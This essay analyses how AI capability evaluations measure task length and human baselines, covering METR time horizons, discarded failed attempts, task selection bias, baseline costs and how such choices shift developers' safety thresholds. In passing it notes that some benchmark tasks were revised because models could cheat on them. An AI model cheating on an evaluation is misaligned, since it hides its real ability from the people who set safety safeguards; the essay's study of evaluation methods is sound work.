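After choosing which people to test, an evaluator has to decide which of their attempts to count and which tasks to give them. METR uses only successful attempts to set a task's length, and benchmark developers tend to pick tasks that current AI models fail. Either choice can make an AI system look stronger or weaker than it is.

### When only successes count

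Suppose engineers' times on a task have a median of eight hours and follow a log-normal distribution, so the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.8, about two-thirds of engineers need between 3.6 and 18 hours. METR infers a similar standard deviation, 0.78, for its own baseliners.

Now suppose everyone stops after eight hours. Only the faster half will have finished. The average of the lower half of a bell curve is about 0.8 standard deviations below the middle, so the geometric mean of the successful times is

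8 × exp(−0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 4.2 hours

The evaluator would record an eight-hour task as taking 4.2 hours. The table shows the same calculation for other tasks, with the same spread and eight-hour limit.

| True median time | Share who finish | Geometric mean of successful times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.0 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.2 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.1 hours |
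| 32 hours | 4% | 5.8 hours |

The longest task takes 16 times as long as the shortest, but the times from successful attempts make it look only three times as long. An AI system that solves the 16-hour task gets credit for a task of about five hours. Counting only successes therefore makes time horizons too short, especially for the strongest systems, and makes progress look slower than it is.

The example is fairly realistic, because METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, and often fewer than half succeeded on the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated how long these tasks take, and so may have underestimated the pace of AI progress.

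### Survival analysis

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that each of those patients lived past the end of it. Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods that use this partial information. Applied to task times, it treats an engineer who stops after eight hours as someone who needs more than eight hours.

Let f(t) be the probability density of finishing at time t, and F(t) the probability of having finished by then. Each success at time t contributes f(t), and each person who stops at time c contributes 1 − F(c), the probability of needing longer than c. The maximum likelihood estimate is the distribution of times that maximizes the product of these terms.

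Suppose three engineers finish in 3, 4 and 6 hours and three others stop after 8 hours without finishing. The geometric mean of the successes is 4.2 hours. If we assume a log-normal distribution with the same spread as before, survival analysis gives a median of 7.9 hours.

The method assumes that people who stop would otherwise have been as likely to finish soon as those who carry on. This is reasonable if a time limit stops everyone. But if people quit when they realize they are far from a solution, they probably would have needed longer than the method assumes, and the estimate will still be too short. Early failures also provide little information. If somebody submits a wrong guess after ten minutes, we learn only that the task would have taken that person more than ten minutes.

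### Why METR leaves failures out

METR agrees, in a note on the limitations of its method, that survival analysis would lengthen the measured times. It left out failed attempts partly because it would have needed many more attempts per task to estimate how people's chance of success rises with time. Its main reason, though, was that baseliners often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. Some lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps interruption or boredom.

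METR wants to know how long a task takes someone with the right background. If an engineer who has never programmed a graphics processor gives up on a task that requires it, the failure provides little evidence about that time. If METR counted the failure, the task would look longer, and every AI system that solved it would look more capable.

The argument doesn't cover every failure. Kwa and colleagues point out that some tasks may require a lucky guess, in which case people and models can fail for the same reason. Ideally, researchers would sort the failures by cause and count only the relevant ones. METR may be able to try this because it recorded baseliners' screens and voices to prevent cheating, although a recording won't always show why somebody gave up.

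### A reanalysis with the failures included

In a reanalysis published on November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler estimated how much these decisions matter. METR's standard fit treats each human time as exact. The reanalysis accounted for uncertainty from failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and the use of rough estimates where no human succeeded, and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times.

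| Quantity | Effect |
|---|---|
| Doubling time | changes by less than 10% in every version |
| Horizons, when failed attempts count | rise by 28 to 47% |
| Horizons, if all human times are wrong by as much as people typically differ | change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Uncertainty ranges of the horizons | widen by 14% |

Counting failures would raise a four-hour horizon to between five and six hours. If horizons double every 131 days, that increase equals about seven to ten weeks of progress, and a factor of 2.3 equals about five months.

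The doubling time is stable because METR's formula depends only on the ratio of the task's length to the system's horizon. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long, and the doubling time stays the same. An error changes the doubling time only if it is proportionally larger for some task lengths than for others.

If harder tasks had stronger baseliners, a bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test, that would cause an error of this kind. Suppose AI systems' true horizon rises from one hour to eight in 21 months, or three doublings at seven months each. If the people who attempted the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who attempted the one-hour tasks, METR would record the eight-hour tasks as taking four hours. It would see only two doublings and calculate a doubling time of 10.5 months.

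This bias would make progress look slower than it is. It would also be impossible to detect from the times alone, because a strong engineer could take four hours on a hard task and an average engineer could take four hours on an easier one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. The most direct test would have the same people attempt both short and long tasks.

### Baseliners with little reason to persist

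METR paid bonuses for completing tasks and for being faster than other baseliners. Kwa and colleagues say this encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Suppose a stuck baseliner has a 30% chance of earning a $200 bonus with three more hours of work, and an 80% chance of earning the same bonus on a new task in two hours. Switching has the higher expected pay, even if the baseliner could have solved the first task.

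A quick guess can also be right. It then enters the data as a very fast success and makes the task look shorter.

METR can measure how reliable its baseliners were by fitting its usual success curve to their results. Their 50% horizon was only 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight. At the time of the 2025 paper, this implied that AI models would overtake people within seven months. Kwa and colleagues considered the human figure artificially low because so many failures seemed to result from the payment scheme.

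One proposal would nevertheless use the baseliners' success curve as the standard. Because people also fail more often on longer tasks, it defines an AI system's horizon as the task length at which the system becomes less reliable than the baseliners, rather than the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. GPT-5's horizon at the time was about 4.5 hours by this measure, compared with about 2.3 hours at the 50% threshold. Horizons were doubling every 1.9 months by the new measure and every seven months by the old one.

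The idea is attractive because nobody expects a person to complete 50% of tasks at every length. The trouble is that the crossing point depends heavily on the slopes of the two curves. In METR's formula, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^b, where h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. The AI system's odds equal the baseliners' odds when

ln t = (b₁ ln h₁ − b₂ ln h₂) / (b₁ − b₂)

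where 1 stands for the AI system and 2 for the baseliners. If the slopes are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and the answer can be enormous. The next table uses an invented AI system with a four-hour horizon and baseliners with a horizon of 1.5 hours.

| AI system's slope | Baseliners' slope | AI is more reliable on tasks up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 540 hours |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 73,000 hours |
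| 0.60 | 0.30 | 11 hours |

The same happened with a real model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its horizon measured against METR's baseliners was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The baseliners' fitted success rate on METR's longest tasks was 22%. If we assume better-motivated people would succeed about twice as often on those tasks, Claude's horizon falls to 36 minutes.

Neither number is a useful estimate of what Claude can do. The proposal's author concluded that METR needs better human baselines, and found that the stronger baseline moved the projected date for AI to match people at every task length only from early to late 2026. But that date also comes from extending the human curve far beyond the tasks people attempted. The curve puts people's success rate on month-long tasks at about 3%, and it's hard to know whether that reflects the tasks or the baseliners.

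The slope of the human curve is also difficult to interpret. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites fits in which success falls more slowly with task length for people than for leading models. In those fits, doubling task length from the point where the success rate is 50% lowers the rate to about 41% for people and 27% to 35% for the models. The paper argues that results from a collection of different tasks can't show that people become less likely to fail as they settle into a task, because differences between the tasks can produce the same curve.

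Differences between baseliners could have a similar effect. Suppose half of them lack the necessary expertise and fail every task, while the others solve 90% of one-hour tasks and 80% of eight-hour tasks. The group's success rate then falls only from 45% to 40%, a low, flat curve that doesn't describe either half of the group.

### Tasks chosen because models fail them

A benchmark that every model can solve is of little use, so developers look for tasks that current models fail. Some filter questions individually, and Kwa and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions whose developers screened each candidate question against the best language models available at the time.

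This kind of filtering makes AI look weaker relative to people, including experts. If two questions are equally hard for people but the models can solve only one, the filter removes that one. The remaining questions therefore overrepresent what the models were bad at.

Removing questions that a model answers correctly can also exaggerate the first improvements after a benchmark appears. Suppose a model always solves 200 of 1,000 candidate questions, always fails 400, and solves each of the other 400 half the time. Its accuracy is 40%. If the developers test it once and remove every question it gets right, about 600 remain. The model scored 0% on those questions in the filtering run, but it would score about 17% on a second run, because it would solve half of the 200 or so that it had failed by chance.

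Another model with the same 40% accuracy but unrelated weaknesses would score about 40% on the filtered test. The filter would put it far ahead of an equally good model. In practice, models tend to fail many of the same questions, so the gap would be smaller.

METR selects tasks less strictly. According to its note, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in one or two years. It tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but accepts that some selection bias is possible. If the selected tasks are harder for AI than other tasks of the same length, current models' measured horizons are too short. Later models may then seem to improve unusually fast as developers fix the weaknesses that led METR to choose those tasks.

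Two features of the 2025 suite limit this bias. HCAST, which supplied most of the longer tasks, was designed to be realistic rather than as difficult as possible. The very short tasks were written before their writers saw any model's results.

METR removed five of its 71 short tasks because more than one baseliner had failed them. This makes people's success rate on the shortest tasks look higher than it was on the original set. If the five tasks were confusing or ambiguous, removing them probably raised the AI models' success rate as well.

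### Few tasks, on topics that developers train for

The choice of tasks matters more when there are few of them. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* notes that the leading models in 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Solving one more of those tasks would raise a model's success rate in that range by about seven percentage points.

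Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks that take people between one and two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. It had solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled down the whole curve fitted to its results. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and one post suggests that Anthropic had avoided training the model for such work because of the risk of misuse. If so, the selection of tasks made the horizon understate the model's general programming ability.

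For most developers, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. HCAST's task descriptions are public, and many of the tasks in this range involve cybersecurity or machine learning, which developers have their own reasons to train for. A developer could therefore raise its models' horizons without trying to, and the gain would overstate progress on other kinds of work. A METR employee replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the choice of success curve, which answers the post's statistical objection but not the one about training.

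### Tasks that a program can grade

METR's original suite used only tasks that a program could score, which excluded much of the work that requires judgment. A program can check whether code runs faster, but not whether somebody chose a worthwhile research question. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical grading favors clear-cut tasks over the messier work people do in practice.

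Developers also train on gradable tasks, so a benchmark made of such tasks will overestimate real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the training tasks. METR's note says this is hard to achieve. Horizons measured on gradable tasks therefore tend to overstate the length of ordinary work tasks that AI can complete. Naam's evidence from inside AI companies also suggests this, though staff there also choose which tasks to give to AI.

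### Tasks that stand alone

METR's tasks are self-contained, so a person can start one without knowing the project or consulting colleagues. This makes it possible to give the same task to people and AI agents, but it leaves out a large part of professional work. Kwa and colleagues list several other differences from real jobs:

- No task involves working with or competing against other agents.
- The surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them.
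- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake, partly because human baselines for such tasks would cost more.

Most of these omissions probably make AI systems look more capable of doing whole jobs than they are. They matter more for longer tasks, because most projects that take people months require collaboration. According to METR's note, an AI system with a three-year horizon might be able to complete a three-year project with a manager's regular feedback, or it might be able to do an employee's job independently. METR can't tell which, because none of its tasks involve repeated exchanges with a person.

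The effect on the trend is less clear. In Kwa and colleagues' data, models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. This suggests that cleaner tasks inflate the horizons but don't change the doubling time much, at least for models up to early 2025 and within the limited range of messiness that METR could test.

### Missing baselines for the longest tasks

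Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite have no valid measured human time. These include most of the long tasks. One reason for rejecting the human data was that too few people had succeeded, so the tasks that people found hardest were especially likely to have an estimated time instead of a measured one.

We can't tell from METR's method whether its estimates of task times are too short or too long. For the 2025 paper, METR based them partly on test runs that didn't follow the usual rules and on similar tasks that people had completed. If the times for those similar tasks came only from successful attempts, the estimates may be too short as well, which would make the horizons of models that solve the tasks too short. But an estimator could just as easily overestimate the time an unfamiliar task takes, and even random errors tend to make the longest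 50% horizons too long.

METR's note argues that such errors would hardly affect the long-run doubling time, because task lengths in its suite span a factor of about 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the times at the top of the range are double what they should be, the true range is about 12 doublings, which changes the trend by only about 8%.

Recent progress covers a much smaller range. Suppose leading models' measured horizons rise from one hour to 12, which is 3.6 doublings. If the one-hour tasks have accurate times but the 12-hour tasks really take six hours, the true increase is 2.6 doublings, and the true doubling time is almost 40% longer than the measured one. According to the note, METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that errors of this kind could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

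## What each anchor costs

Most of METR's longest tasks have no measured human time, in large part because of cost. In METR's note on limitations, one of the 2025 paper's main authors calls making tasks and timing people on them "super expensive" and says the team did only as much of each as it needed for a sound result.

The main cost of a human baseline is

tasks × successes wanted per task ÷ success rate × hours per attempt × hourly pay

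Suppose an evaluator wants three successful attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours. If 60% of attempts succeed, that requires 50 × 3 ÷ 0.6 = 250 attempts, or 10,000 hours of work. At $100 an hour, the attempts cost $1 million, including $400,000 for failures. Failed attempts cost less when people give up early, but success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer. At 22%, the fitted rate for METR's baseliners on its longest tasks, the same data would cost $2.7 million.

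The formula leaves out recruitment, preparation and checking. *TasteVal* paid its 24 specialists for 4 to 16 hours of reading each, or 96 to 384 hours in total, before anyone started a task. Someone also has to review METR's screen recordings of its baseliners.

Evaluators may also have to repeat baselines when a task changes. For its January 2026 update, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could cheat. It revised the human time for only 13 of those 40. Some of the changes probably didn't affect how long people need. But if a quarter of the tasks in our example needed new baselines, the cost would rise by $250,000.

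### Published figures

Few evaluators publish what they spent. HCAST's lead author, David Rein, guessed in a podcast interview (*47*, Filan, 2026) that its baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. METR's 2025 paper drew on 2,529 hours of human work across HCAST, RE-Bench and the very short tasks. At $100 an hour, that work would cost about $250,000.

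RE-Bench is easier to budget for. Its baseliners work for a fixed eight hours and try to get the best score they can, so a weak result is still usable and nobody has to pay for a replacement. At $100 an hour, each attempt costs $800.

Short questions can also take people a long time to answer if there are many of them. Skilled non-experts spent an average of over 30 minutes on each GPQA question, so one attempt at each of the 448 questions would take more than 224 hours.

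Some baselines are much cheaper. *CentaurEval* (2025), a study of people working with AI coding agents, paid 45 experts about $40 each, or $1,800 in total, plus $480 for software subscriptions. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for web agents, estimates that one attempt at all 110 of its tasks would cost $4,950, assuming three hours per task and $15 an hour, but its researchers still didn't run a controlled baseline. The same work would cost $33,000 at $100 an hour, so low totals partly reflect low pay, which may not attract the professionals an evaluator needs.

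Rein told Filan that making the tasks cost METR even more than timing people on them. *AgentSynth* (2025) reports that creating the 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, took 3,000 hours, or about 17 hours per task. *AgentSynth* uses language models to generate computer tasks for about $0.60 per recorded solution. This removes most of the cost of writing a task but doesn't show how hard the task is for people.

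### What more baselines buy

People's times on the same task typically differ by a factor of about 2.3, the figure ErnestScribbler used for a shared error in METR's task times. One successful attempt therefore estimates a task's time to within about that factor. As with expert ratings, the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so averaging four successful times halves the error on the log scale, from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.5.

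Using more baseliners doesn't reduce an error they all share, such as the extra time that newcomers to a project need. The last column of the table adds a shared error, typically a factor of 1.5, which is a figure we made up. The costs are for a 40-hour task, with the pay and success rate from our example.

| Successful attempts | Cost | Typical random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
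| 1 | $6,700 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 2.5 |
| 2 | $13,300 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 2.0 |
| 4 | $26,700 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.8 |
| 16 | $106,700 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.6 |

Going from four successes to 16 costs $80,000 per task and barely improves the total. The money would usually be better spent on more tasks.

To see when, let s be the spread of people's log times on one task, and d the spread in difficulty for AI among tasks that take people equally long. With T tasks and n successes on each, the squared error of an average over the tasks is

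(d² + s²/n) / T

Making a task costs K and each success costs c, so the total cost is T(K + nc). For a given budget, the error is smallest when

n = (s/d) × √(K/c)

If the two spreads are equal and a task takes 17 hours to make, an evaluator should aim for about three successes on a one-hour task, because each success takes only 1.7 paid hours. A success on a 40-hour task takes 67 paid hours, so a second is worth collecting only if making another task would take more than 133 hours. AI systems often do much worse on some tasks than on others of the same length, which makes d larger and strengthens the case for making more tasks.

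METR's January 2026 update shows the benefit of estimating human times instead of measuring them. It more than doubled the number of tasks of at least eight hours, while the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's uncertainty range still dropped from 21 hours to 12, although the estimate itself rose slightly. But METR calculated that range by resampling tasks and AI attempts, so it doesn't include errors in the human times. If METR's time estimates for the long tasks are all too high, the range will be too high as well, even if it is narrow.

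More attempts per task are worth the money when a claim depends on a few particular tasks, such as the steps in a dangerous procedure. They also reduce the random errors that inflate the longest time horizons.

### The cost of running AI systems

Evaluators pay for a human baseline once, but they have to run every new AI system. To run the models for their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used the equivalent of about 50,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 AI chip, which would cost about $100,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The tasks needed another 2,000 H100-hours and 50,000 hours on ordinary processors.

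Kwa and colleagues valued human time at $143.61 an hour, based on a Google engineer's salary. More than 80% of the successful AI attempts cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost at that rate. In our example, a person costs $4,000 per attempt. At a tenth of that, $400, eight attempts at each of the 50 tasks would cost $160,000 per model, and six models would cost almost as much as the human baseline. This estimate is rough because METR's tasks were shorter and failed attempts may cost more than successful ones.

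Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. This helps evaluators of the strongest new models less, because those models are rarely cheap.

Tasks in AI research also require computing for experiments, whether a person or an AI does them. METR's expenditure horizon is the level of spending above which people achieve more for the money than an AI agent does. It measures human labor, the computing for experiments and the cost of running the AI in the same currency. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where, according to The Decoder, people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Volunteers already contribute to the contest, so METR didn't have to recruit people for the human results.

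If no program can grade the work, evaluating each new system also takes experts' time. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) held AI systems to the standards Epoch AI applies to its own staff, on tasks such as graphic design and planning research, and found this more work than running most standard benchmarks. Cheaper graders may not save much. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade solutions to METR's own code issues, contractors took eight minutes per solution and their scores correlated at only 50 to 60%. The maintainers took 3.5 minutes, with correlations of 88 to 91%.

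### The four anchors compared

The table gives rough costs for one 40-hour task that already exists, using the same assumptions as before. The figures for expert judgment and task features are guesses.

| Anchor | Cost per task | Delay | Updating | Main remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance | $20,000 for three successes | Months | New attempts if the task changes | Unrepresentative baseliners and discarded failures |
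| Expert judgment | $75 for three experts, 15 minutes each | Days | New ratings if the task changes | Mistakes that the experts share |
| AI results | Nothing if results exist, otherwise about $3,200 per model | Until enough models have attempted it | A new fit as models change | Dependence on the set of models, and no clear level for unsolved tasks |
| Task features | Under $1 for a language model to apply 18 rubrics | Hours, once the rubrics exist | New ratings if the task changes | Levels that nobody has checked against people's results |

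Adaptive testing can reduce the cost of running later models once item difficulties are known.

Expert judgment looks surprisingly good on random error. Two independent estimates are about as precise as one measured time. Here the two estimates would cost $50, while the one successful attempt needed to measure a time would cost $6,700. The best reason to pay for measurement is that it can reveal errors that all the experts share.

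### Mixed designs

Measuring human times for a few tasks and using them to correct the experts' estimates for the rest is much cheaper than a full baseline. In our example, one success on each of ten randomly chosen tasks would cost about $67,000 instead of $1 million. Given METR's noise figures, the correction would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Individual estimates would still be off by a factor of nearly three, but the evaluator would know roughly whether the whole scale was too high or too low.

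The correction would be less reliable for the long tasks in METR's January suite, because only five have measured times. If each of those times came from a single success and the noise is the same at that length, the correction would be accurate only to within a factor of 1.8.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) combined estimated and measured times for a benchmark built by professionals, including former consultants, investment bankers and corporate lawyers. Experts completed 96 of the tasks, a fifth of the total, from scratch, without having worked on them before. They took 1.37 hours on average. The estimate for the same tasks was 1.70 hours, or 24% higher. The paper reports an overestimate of 33%, but that figure seems to come from comparing the measured average with the 1.82-hour estimate for the whole benchmark. If these times are as noisy as METR's, chance alone could produce a 24% difference.

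The check also found minor problems with the prompt, scoring rubric or other details in 10% of the sampled tasks, and the researchers then applied the fixes to the rest of the benchmark. One attempt at each of the 96 tasks takes about 130 hours, compared with 660 for the whole set.

Human times can also be a by-product of making a benchmark. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* estimates completion times from the edit histories of reference documents, leaving out breaks of more than an hour. This costs almost nothing, but someone who helped create a task may work on it differently from a newcomer, so a few independent attempts would still be a useful check.

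An evaluator could also use Nguyen and Fithian's curve in reverse, to estimate human times from AI difficulty for tasks that only AI systems have attempted. The estimates would be poor between two and 30 minutes, where the curve is nearly flat. The method would also depend on the new tasks following the same curve, which a human baseline is supposed to test.

### Is expert judgment becoming scarce?

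Mixed designs save money on measuring difficulty, but someone still has to write tasks that challenge the best systems. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that the experts who can write such tasks are becoming the main constraint on AI evaluation.

In their model, an item's power to separate leading systems is

φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ peaks when the item's difficulty equals the capability of the best systems. Exposure measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far developers or models have already learned the item or optimized for it. As benchmarks saturate, evaluators need harder items. Esposito and Zhang assume that an item's cost rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because fewer people can write harder items. They expect private companies to invest too little in benchmarks, because the producer pays for a good benchmark but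 everyone benefits from it.

Over 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was close to zero for routine tasks and 35 to 50% for professionals with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

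This supports the claim that expert judgment is scarce, but not that its cost rises ever more steeply. The data compare tasks of different difficulty, and don't show whether pay rises as AI improves. They cover training work as well as evaluation, and micro1 has a commercial interest in the value of expert labor. Longer tasks also add more to the cost of human baselines than higher pay does. Even a 50% pay premium would raise the cost of our example from $1 million to $1.5 million, whereas extending the tasks from 40 hours to a 167-hour working month would raise it to $4.2 million.

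The case is stronger for designing and grading evaluations. METR's contractors could not match the maintainers' consistency, and Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The shortage could ease if models get better at that work, and Claude Opus 5.5 was already close to METR's standard. Open-ended contests also reduce the need for new items, because a faster training program still earns a better score even after AI systems have beaten the human record.

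Esposito and Zhang recommend funding benchmarks publicly and keeping current items secret, while publishing how evaluators write the items, choose experts and test for leaks. Secrecy would make each expensive item last longer, but outside researchers could not check the items for faults until the benchmark's owners retired them.

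## How the choice of anchor changes safety claims

In their safety policies, AI developers promise stronger safeguards once a system reaches a stated level of capability. Most of these levels are defined by comparison with people, so a developer can't tell whether a system has reached one without deciding which people to compare it with and how to measure their performance.

### Thresholds in human terms

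In OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model reaches one of the levels in Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

Anthropic's policy uses the speed of research instead. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the July 2026 version sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research. The company must observe or expect this pace, and AI must plausibly be the cause. The baseline is therefore what human researchers achieved with little help from AI.

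Safety claims about biology usually concern novices. One criterion in OpenAI's 2025 framework is whether a model gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly referred to people with an undergraduate science degree.

Cyber thresholds are less tied to human skill. OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, so it is defined by the targets instead of a human attacker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, does use human skill levels. In December 2025 it reported that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, and that one model had completed expert-level tasks, which typically require over ten years of experience.

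These descriptions are easy to understand but hard to test. One mid-career engineer can work several times faster than another, and saying that a task requires ten years of experience is a judgment about who could do it rather than a measurement of people doing it.

### A 40-hour threshold

Suppose a developer promises tighter security once its AI system can do tasks that take an expert 40 hours. An evaluator measures a 50% time horizon of 30 hours, so the system appears to be below the threshold. The table shows what happens if the evaluator changes one choice at a time.

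| Change to the measurement | Horizon | Over 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 hours | No |
| Count failed human attempts (40% longer) | 42 hours | Yes |
| Correct for random errors in task lengths (30% shorter) | 21 hours | No |
| Time people who know the project (a fifth of the time) | 6 hours | No |
| Require 80% success instead of 50% | 5 hours | No |

The 40% rise is within the range that ErnestScribbler found for METR's tasks, and the 30% cut is METR's own rough guess for leading models. Applying both gives 29 hours, almost the original figure. The 80% horizon assumes a success curve with a slope of 0.8, which is typical of METR's 2025 results.

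If horizons double every 3.6 months, a system at 30 hours will reach 40 hours in about six weeks, but a system at 6 hours will take about ten months. The choice of people alone could therefore delay the safeguards by more than eight months.

The right figure depends on why the developer chose 40 hours. If it was worried about AI doing what its own staff, who know the code, can do in a week, the relevant horizon is 6 hours. If it had newly hired contractors in mind, the relevant horizon is 30 or 42 hours. The developer could also keep the contractors' times and raise the threshold to 200 hours, the time contractors would need for work that takes its staff 40. Either way, it has to use the same group to set the threshold and measure the horizon.

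Statistical uncertainty may be just as important. For example, the 95% range that Cotra gave for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, includes the 40-hour threshold. The model would have passed a policy that compares only the central estimate with the threshold, but failed one that requires the whole range to be below it.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research work, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

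On November 18, OpenAI published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, with success rates for tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

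An agent can fail more than half of three-hour tasks and still count as a research intern capable of three days' work, because the definition allows human direction and doesn't specify a success rate. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. A threshold that allows any amount of help and any number of failures is easy to meet.

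For the September report, OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated rather than measured human time and used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those were mostly open-ended tasks that agents handle badly, leaving them out made the success rates too high. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, but the time bands still come from estimates.

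### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. At 80% success, the internal time horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whose data came from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. On benchmarks, the same models had horizons of roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

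We can roughly check the OpenAI figure by fitting METR's success curve to the two October success rates. If we place each band at its geometric middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon is 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is 16 minutes, which agrees with Naam. However, 16 minutes is far below either band, so small errors in the success rates change the 80% horizon a lot. If success in the longer band had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would barely change.

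The choice of success rate also affects how fast progress looks. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks had predicted. Fitting the same curve to the March figures gives:

| Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

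At 50% success, the internal data show progress only slightly slower than METR's benchmark trend. At 80%, they show very little progress, but that result is extrapolated from two bands in which agents' success rates were always below 50%.

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the capability index may be the wrong measure. The benchmark figures are METR time horizons converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured directly on these models. But when Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, explaining a factor of 33 would require a conversion error of about 25 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

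Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could affect Naam's larger ratios, 133 and 177, which compare the two companies' internal data with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models available on September 1. It doesn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each model with itself.

The third objection is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to reproduce a result that was wrong. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents solved 54% and 41% of the possible tasks in the two bands. The 80% horizon on possible tasks would be about 34 minutes, and the ratio would fall from 33 to about 16.

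Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that this choice may have changed over the period. If researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved, the success rates understate the improvement. But researchers have little reason to delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the delegated tasks may be easier for AI than research work in general.

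The choice of people could explain more of the gap than any of these objections. METR's benchmark times come from people new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know its code, and newcomers would take five times as long, the 34 minutes would become almost three hours. The benchmark horizon would then be about three times as long as the internal one, instead of 33 times. The factor of five and the 15% are only assumptions, but they show that much of the disagreement could come from different definitions of an hour of human work.

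### What "twice as fast" means

METR spent eleven weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and interviewed about 15 of the company's employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 5, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

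Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which derives both abilities and difficulties from AI systems' results. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, analysts fit two connected straight lines to the scores over time and divide the second slope by the first.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's results:

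| Analysis | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

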